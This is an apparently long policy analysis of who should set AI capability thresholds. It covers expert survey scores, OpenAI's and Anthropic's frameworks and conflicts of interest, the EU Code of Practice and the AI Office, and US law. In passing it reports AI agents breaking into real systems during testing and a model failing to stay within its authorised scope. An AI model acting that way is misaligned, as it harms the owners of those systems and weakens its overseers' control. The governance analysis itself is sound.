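Of the 98 statements, the one about companies setting thresholds alone scored lowest. The one about making thresholds verifiable by outsiders scored highest, at 1.56, followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process, at 1.54.

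The near-neutral score for joint setting probably reflects divided opinion rather than indifference. The statement was not among the five that drew the most neutral answers or the five that drew the most "I don't know" answers, so most respondents must have taken a side and roughly cancelled each other out. Some may have disliked the statement's example, in which governments set outer limits and companies set the individual thresholds.

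Panels were clearly the most popular option, but the statement didn't specify who would appoint the members, how they would vote or whether companies could block a decision. Respondents may have been endorsing quite different bodies.

The experts were more accepting of companies checking their own models. The statement that companies should assess whether their systems exceed thresholds scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for state bodies and 1.28 for accredited third parties. The wording explains some of the gap between 0.79 and the −1.43, since companies could assess their own models while others checked them too. Even so, the answers suggest that experts object less to companies measuring models than to companies alone deciding where the threshold should be.

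Academic and research institutions scored highest, at 1.43, when respondents were asked who should contribute to the process. AI companies scored 1.12, the people most affected by the risks 1.04 and the public 0.66. Some respondents worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute usefully. That worry applies more to designing a test than to deciding how much risk people should have to live with.

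The sample limits what these scores can show. Among those who gave their details, 31.0% lived in the United States, 16.4% in Britain and 13.8% in France, and 64.7% were men. Only 21.6% worked in the private sector, and they were less supportive of companies notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else). More industry staff in the sample might have changed the averages. Schuett and colleagues call the results "suggestive rather than authoritative" and acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also predates OpenAI's current framework and its ruling on Astra.

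The survey offers some evidence about sociological legitimacy, since it shows that specialists in late 2024 were unlikely to accept companies alone setting thresholds. It can't show whether the wider public would accept that arrangement. It also can't establish normative legitimacy, because Estlund's question applies to the respondents too, and their expertise doesn't entitle them to choose who governs everyone else. Their views on conflicts of interest deserve more weight, since many of them know the companies and the evidence well.

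The researchers also ran a public consultation on an OECD website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Its 45 participants were far too few to represent the public. Several were prominent specialists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and four names also appear in the survey's list of participants. Twelve participants emphasised expert assessment and eight emphasised public consultation. The researchers asked six questions, none of them directly about who should set thresholds, though one was about how "governments or companies" could set them.

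## Can developers fairly set thresholds for their own models?

Developers do best on the test of competence. They can study a model during training, before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's Critical thresholds apply during development, so an outside body that saw only finished models would decide too late whether a model had crossed one. Developers also have all the test results, including those from versions they never release.

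Developers can revise their thresholds quickly. Anthropic revised its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026, a pace that few legislatures could match. Tests also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

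Developers' drafts have also been useful to lawmakers in California, New York and the EU, who built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Companies borrow from each other too. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, criteria it took partly from Meta.

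### Five conflicts of interest

A developer that declares a threshold crossed may have to delay a product, and it loses revenue while it waits. The cut-off rule shows how this could distort a ruling even if the developer reads every test correctly. The developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm (*F*), but most of the harm from a miss (*M*) falls on other people. Suppose it bears all of *F* and only a share *s* of *M*. If it considered only its own losses, it would declare a crossing when

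*p* > *F* / (*F* + *s* × *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, society as a whole would want a model held back once the probability that it has crossed the threshold reaches 1%. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm from a miss would not hold it back until the probability reached about 9%. The developer would therefore release a model with a 5% chance of having crossed, which the public would want held back.

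Competition makes a false alarm more expensive, because customers may go to a rival during the delay. It can also shift the baseline for judging risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

Staff who own shares in a developer have a personal stake in how it rules on its models. Anthropic addresses this problem when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports by requiring that neither the reviewers, their organisation, nor anyone above them in it have a financial interest in Anthropic. It sets no such condition for the two executives who rule on its models.

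A developer also controls the tests, including how many times to run them, how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities and how to count refusals. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. That may be true, but the lack of detail makes it harder for outsiders to notice if a company drops a test because it disliked the result.

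Finally, the company that has to obey the threshold also writes it. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had a decent reason, since the shorter interval led to rushed testing. But a company under an outside regulator usually can't respond to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed.

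### Who decides inside the companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The Safety Advisory Group has more power earlier in the process, because it approves the threat models from which OpenAI derives its thresholds.

It is less clear who now supplies the group's evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cites a Financial Times report that, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in separate teams reportedly took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, OpenAI doesn't need anyone else's permission to reorganise these staff.

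Anthropic's own experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, which discusses whether the company believes it has crossed any thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

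The same two executives propose changes to the thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A single employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, helps to propose the thresholds, makes judgment calls about what the policy means, and decides whether a model has crossed them.

Google DeepMind's decisions stay inside the company too, which was the complaint that Newman and colleagues made about its cyber threshold in 2025.

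### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds compared

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High: gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training | Gives significant help to people with basic technical training |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Critical (biological only): enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work without human help | Replaces scarce world-leading experts for a well-funded team |
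| Cyberattack | High and Critical levels | None |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Critical: replaces researchers at a superhuman level, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress |
| Sabotage by a model | Under research, with no threshold | Applies when people rely heavily on a model that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to catastrophe |

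The two companies' thresholds for known biological weapons are close, but those for AI research are further apart. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times the earlier trend, is more than double but well short of five times. This doesn't show that the model crossed Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic uses a different baseline and also requires signs that progress will keep accelerating. But two developers could correctly reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence under their own policies.

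The largest difference is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds but Anthropic doesn't. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation", as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted at the time. Its policy still had no cyber threshold in version 3.0, from February 2026, or in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic has also found evidence that its models breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

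One possible explanation is that Anthropic reserves its policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and doubts that cyberattacks would be that bad. Anthropic can still restrict a model because of the model's cyber abilities, but it has not set a threshold at which it must do so, so outsiders can't accuse it of ignoring one.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

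When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, it paused some of its work. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended to prepare models for release, and was holding back its largest planned run of such training. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not continue until their work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

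On 1 September, before releasing Astra, OpenAI ruled that the model had reached the Critical level. This is evidence against the charge of bias, because the company could have avoided the ruling by arguing that Astra's successes didn't cover "many" hardened systems.

The circumstances weaken the evidence, though. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI was already under scrutiny and would have struggled to defend a reassuring ruling. A Critical label also advertises a model's power to customers who want it for defence.

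The decision that Astra's safeguards were good enough is harder to assess. OpenAI resumed the large training run on 28 August, four days before the ruling, and began a restricted release of Astra on 3 September. It made both decisions itself, and both served its commercial interests. Its safeguards may well have been adequate by then, but a company can rule honestly that a model has crossed a threshold and still be too lenient about the safeguards it needs to continue.

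Under OpenAI's framework, these decisions belonged to its leadership, and the outsiders it had promised to involve in testing had no vote. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that OpenAI had also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, but only as an advisory group.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Here too the decision was OpenAI's. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that the Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations and that a board committee oversees them.

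OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is the best evidence that it will sometimes put safety before revenue. But the problem was how the model behaved, and OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do. The decision is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's willingness to use its discretion than about its ability to write fair thresholds.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its own rules

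Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

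Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research in two situations, although PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* gives the impression that pausing disappeared from the policy altogether. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

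Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

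This argument could be correct, since a pause would protect few people if an equally dangerous model were available elsewhere. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would harm the developer's interests, and competition is one of the main reasons it would.

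Under the company's procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. The procedure doesn't require Anthropic to consult regulators, the public or anyone else. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. thezvi credits Anthropic for saying openly that it wouldn't keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them made future cooperation harder. In a second post, thezvi argues that a policy Anthropic can change at any time ultimately depends on trust.

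Anthropic's rewrite is the strongest support for the charge of bias among the decisions considered here. The company cited competition as its reason for loosening a rule that restrained it. It may have done so in good faith, but it stood to benefit from that argument and also decided whether the argument was good enough.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research raises a similar concern. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. It admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

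Anthropic has since clarified the new version of the threshold twice. In April it specified that AI must double the overall rate of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a model doesn't cross the threshold if progress stays steady or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Both times it chose the interpretation that made the threshold harder to cross. This is sensible for a threshold that is supposed to detect runaway acceleration, and Anthropic published both changes. But an outside body might have chosen the other interpretation at least once.

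### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published an assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs those decisions. They gave reasons for each of the 780 scores.

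Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new research. The gap between the median and best-practice scores was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company that adopted all the best practices would have scored 75%.

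Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. The public and regulators can't judge whether a company accepts too much risk if it hasn't said how much it accepts, which makes meaningful consultation difficult. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company without a stated tolerance still chooses one implicitly when it decides which safeguards to use.

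Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The study is limited because the researchers checked only whether companies had made written commitments, not how good those commitments were or what the companies actually did. They also took their criteria from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write, so a low score partly reflects distance from SaferAI's ideal. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so its 34% was for a version that still included the promise to pause.

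### Do boards, trustees and outside assessors change who sets the threshold?

The OpenAI board's power to reverse a ruling matters most if executives want to release a model that worries the board's Safety and Security Committee. But this power moves the final decision from one part of the company to another.

Anthropic's Trust is more independent, because its members don't profit from a release. In April 2026 it gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. If Anthropic wants to proceed largely because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. But the board only has to consult the Trust on the thresholds themselves.

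Whether outside review is compulsory also depends partly on Anthropic's own judgment. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a Risk Report covers a model that it has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the published version omits important information. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, no review is required unless the Trust asks for one. The check is therefore weakest when Anthropic misses a crossing, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. Anthropic also commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but that covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether it made the right decisions.

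In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four groups. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended). OpenAI's protocols cover access to a secure site, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

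Embedded assessors could greatly reduce a developer's control over the evidence. They may see results that the company would not have published, and they can ask staff about them. But OpenAI hasn't given them authority to write its thresholds or decide whether a model has crossed one. They will check some of the work behind those decisions, which the company will still make.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry goes further than any of these arrangements. The company writes that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is adequate. A developer would still supply much of the evidence, but it would no longer judge its own model.

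## How does the EU divide the task between developers and the Commission?

In the European Union, developers still write their own thresholds, but they must by law control the risks from their most capable models, and a public authority supervises them. This is a form of co-regulation, in which the law sets a duty, industry helps write the detail and a regulator checks the result. The EU's version leaves the large decision of how much risk to accept to the developer.

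### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025.

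The Act gives little detail about what a provider must do to mitigate a risk, or how much risk may remain afterwards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill in the detail. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but must comply with the Act either way.

According to CSET, signing the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. However, the Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission can therefore still object to a provider that has followed the Code.

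### Who wrote the safety chapter?

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. They went through several drafts over nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and other experts, as they explain in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

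The Commission and the member states, not the experts who wrote the Code, were responsible for assessing whether it was adequate and approving it, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission now presents the Code as the way most of the relevant providers meet their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

In March 2025, seven members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to object to an earlier draft of the code of practice. All seven had helped negotiate the Act as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs, who lead work on a law for the Parliament or for their political groups. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports their alarm that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They argued in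 the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, there is no need to narrow its risks further by severity.

The final chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and determine for themselves which of these their models pose. Providers therefore have some say over which harms count, as well as how much harm is too much.

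The drafters also decided against numerical targets. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version.

### What Commitment 4 requires

Commitment 4 of the chapter covers thresholds, under the name "systemic risk tiers". Measure 4.1 specifies what a provider must define, and Measure 4.2 what it must do with the result.

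For each systemic risk, a provider has to define tiers by what a model can do. The tiers may also include the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached yet, presumably so that the provider has its next threshold ready before it needs one. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider can use other criteria, except for the four compulsory risks.

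The provider must then describe and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. When it applies the criteria to a model, it must leave a safety margin in case its assessment is too optimistic. For example, its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities, the model may improve later, or users may get around the safeguards.

The provider puts all this in a written framework, along with the safeguards each tier would require and an estimate of when it will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far. The framework must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead. A provider could apparently satisfy this requirement by writing that outsiders have no influence.

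Measure 4.1 doesn't define "measurable". A natural reading is that some test or observation must be able to show whether a model has reached the tier. A tier that begins when a model completes a particular simulated cyberattack in half of its attempts would qualify. It is less clear that OpenAI's Critical level would, because it uses the word "many" without defining it. A measurable tier doesn't have to be numerical, since Measure 3.4 allows risk to be estimated as "moderate" or "critical", and a provider may build such estimates into its tiers.

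Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the provider can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Neither measure sets a maximum level of risk. The provider chooses the level it will accept, assesses its own model and decides whether the model passes. CSET acknowledges this, but argues that a provider can't conveniently adjust its tolerance just before a release, because it must define its criteria in advance.

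Under the Code, a provider must finalise its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The provider can still update the framework later if it records how and why in a changelog and notifies the office. A signatory that loosened a threshold in its framework, as Anthropic loosened its own policy in February 2026, would have to explain the change to a regulator. But the Code doesn't expressly forbid the change or require the office to approve it first.

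### Two providers and the same biological risk

Suppose providers A and B have built equally capable models with identical safeguards. Tests show that both models give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known pathogen. Each provider has defined a tier at that level of capability, and a higher tier that its model hasn't reached.

Both providers estimate a 2 in 10,000 chance that, despite the safeguards, their model will contribute to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people in the coming year. (These numbers are invented.) Each provider triples its estimate to 6 in 10,000 as a safety margin.

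Provider A accepts a probability of up to 10 in 10,000, so it releases its model. Provider B accepts only 1 in 10,000, so it must hold its model back, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risk again. Both have followed Commitment 4 if they have described and justified their criteria, but B's stricter limit doesn't protect people from A's model.

Two providers could also reach opposite decisions with the same limit, because the Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin without giving a number. Suppose both accept a risk of 5 in 10,000 and estimate the actual risk at 2 in 10,000. A provider that triples its estimate to allow for error gets 6 and has to stop, while one that doubles it gets 4 and can proceed.

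### On what ground could the AI Office object?

The AI Office could most easily object to A's evidence. It might find that A had used outdated tests, ignored a serious incident or chosen a margin too small for the uncertainty. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and a margin that accounts for their limitations, so any of these could be a failure to follow it. But if A's work was sound, the office would have to object to the limit itself.

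Measure 4.1 gives it some basis for that by requiring A to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. But without an independent standard of acceptable risk, the argument soon becomes circular, because A can answer that anything below 10 in 10,000 is acceptable and that its criteria keep the risk below that level.

The office could also appeal to the purpose of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal analysis of a different commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets that commitment by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and its purpose, and applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect. If the office read Commitment 4 the same way, it could reject a limit so high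 that no plausible model would fail. That wouldn't help much with A, because A's limit would stop some models.

The office's best remaining ground for acting is in the Act. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission can require a provider to reduce risk when it finds either a breach or a serious systemic risk. It could therefore restrict A's model even if A had followed the Code. But the Commission would first have to decide that 6 in 10,000 was too high, which would mean setting a threshold itself, one model at a time. A could reasonably complain that nobody had told it the limit beforehand.

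### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Christoph describes an escalating series of powers, backed by fines.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Reported use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and explanations from a provider | Used since August |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts, with access that can include source code | None |
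| Require measures (Article 93) | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Accounts differ on the maximum fine for refusing to provide information. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while an analysis on the legal site Mondaq puts it at 3% or €15 million.

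The Commission plans to start with technical discussions with providers rather than fines. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) calls these discussions the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. The discussions had limits before August. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information.

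The Commission will also need people and equipment to check what providers tell it. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chapter's drafters had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. In September the Commission was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

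### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported a spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026) quotes.

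Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered model safety and security, independent testing, and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

The requests followed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

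On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. The Commission had received incident reports but did not have a complete picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that it had learned of some cases from the press, and said she thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

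Virkkunen also said the Commission could open investigations. The Commission appears to have made no decision against either company by 24 November, when Uuk (2026) described it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* as still gathering information. The questions reported so far concern incidents, testing, monitoring and safety practices, and the Commission has not used them to challenge the level of risk a provider has chosen to accept.

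The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, apply during development. Measure 4.2 also covers development, but signatories accepted it voluntarily. If the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the Commission may be unable to punish a signatory that breaks its commitment during development, when a threshold could do the most good.

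### Signatories and non-signatories

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta refused, and Christoph calls it the most prominent non-signatory.

Meta still has to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission can still fine it. It doesn't have to define risk tiers the way Commitment 4 requires, but it has to show that its own approach satisfies the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail. Signatories can expect what Christoph calls "increased trust".

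That trust is useful to a company, but signing the Code doesn't require the company to accept less risk. A company that hasn't signed could set a stricter threshold than a signatory and still have to answer more questions. The Commission has a practical reason to treat signatories differently, since their documents are easier to compare when they all follow the same structure.

### Does the Code put a public seal on private thresholds?

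Co-regulation is arguably better than the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul. Developers, who know the models, still write the detailed thresholds, but they now have to justify them to the Commission, which can demand more evidence and penalize them. CSET judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. A company also can't avoid the duty to mitigate systemic risk by rewriting its policy, because that duty comes from the Act.

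Co-regulation can also adapt more easily than legislation. The Act's compute threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. The chapter's drafters had written it for about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. If lawmakers had also written a biological threshold into the Act, it could have become outdated in the same way.

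The objection is that a provider can choose how much danger the public must live with, follow the Code's procedure and then benefit from a presumption that it has complied with the law. Elected lawmakers decided that providers must control systemic risks, but not how much risk is acceptable. The experts who drafted the Code left that decision to providers, and so far the Commission has not publicly overruled a provider's choice. The lawmakers' democratic mandate therefore does little to justify the particular level of risk a provider chooses.

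Formally, adhering to the Code doesn't fully protect a provider, since adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance and the Commission can still act against a serious risk. But this power does little to constrain providers' choices if they don't expect the Commission to use it, and the Commission hasn't yet said what level of risk would lead it to act.

A better defence is that nobody could have justified a common limit in 2025. Even a year later, Anterola and colleagues could not put reliable numbers into their biological formula. Requiring providers to state and defend their criteria at least lets the AI Office compare them, and the office could eventually use what it learns to set a minimum. This defence works only if the office can tell whether the providers' evidence is sound. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers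 declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

The Commission could also make a developer's own threshold legally binding, because Article 93 lets it do this with commitments that providers offer to address a systemic risk. OpenAI could, for example, offer to halt development at its Critical level until the AI Office agreed that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would still have written the threshold, but it could no longer decide alone when to resume development.

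## Should legislatures or governments set the thresholds themselves?

An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger the public should live with, because voters can replace its members. That doesn't mean legislators should write capability thresholds themselves, and US legislators have so far avoided it. California and New York regulate frontier developers but let them choose their own thresholds. The federal government relies on voluntary testing, and members of Congress disagree about who should set thresholds and who should be able to stop a model that exceeds them.

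### Harm figures in state law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm a model could contribute to, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and other researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center took these figures from frontier AI laws to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack.

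Neither law sets a capability threshold. Under SB 53, developers design their own risk management, including thresholds, and disclose the evidence for it (with some redactions), while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, defends this arrangement, arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that their disclosures will help lawmakers write better rules later. New York and Illinois have followed California's approach.

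A harm figure can't replace a capability threshold, because the chance that a model causes that much harm depends on who can use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers have equally capable models, and each person who attempts a biological attack with either model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing more than 50 people. One developer offers its model to everyone, and 200 people a year attempt an attack with it. The other allows only vetted customers, and 2 people a year attempt one. The yearly risk is about 1 in 500 for the first model and 1 in 50,000 for the second, but both models would fall on the same side of a capability threshold.

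The harm figures also come without a probability. California's definition covers a foreseeable and material risk but leaves unclear whether a 1 in 50,000 risk is material. If the legislature capped the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year and there were 200 attempts a year, each attempt could have at most a 1 in 2 million chance of success. Evaluators would then need to know which test results show that a model gives attackers better odds than that, and nobody has the data to determine this for biological weapons.

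The figures do determine which outcomes are bad enough to count. California counts damage from a single incident, so if a thousand separate ransomware attacks cost $4 million each, none would come close to the limit, even though together they would do $4 billion of damage.

### What the federal government does now

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

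The White House finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, so outsiders don't know what standards the White House asks companies to meet, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the White House nor the companies have to publish the results or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

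The government shut models down even without a licensing law. That summer, an export control order took Anthropic's frontier models offline for nineteen days, as De Mooy (2026) recounts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy argues that the government relied on pressure in its dealings with developers in those weeks, without published criteria or fixed timelines.

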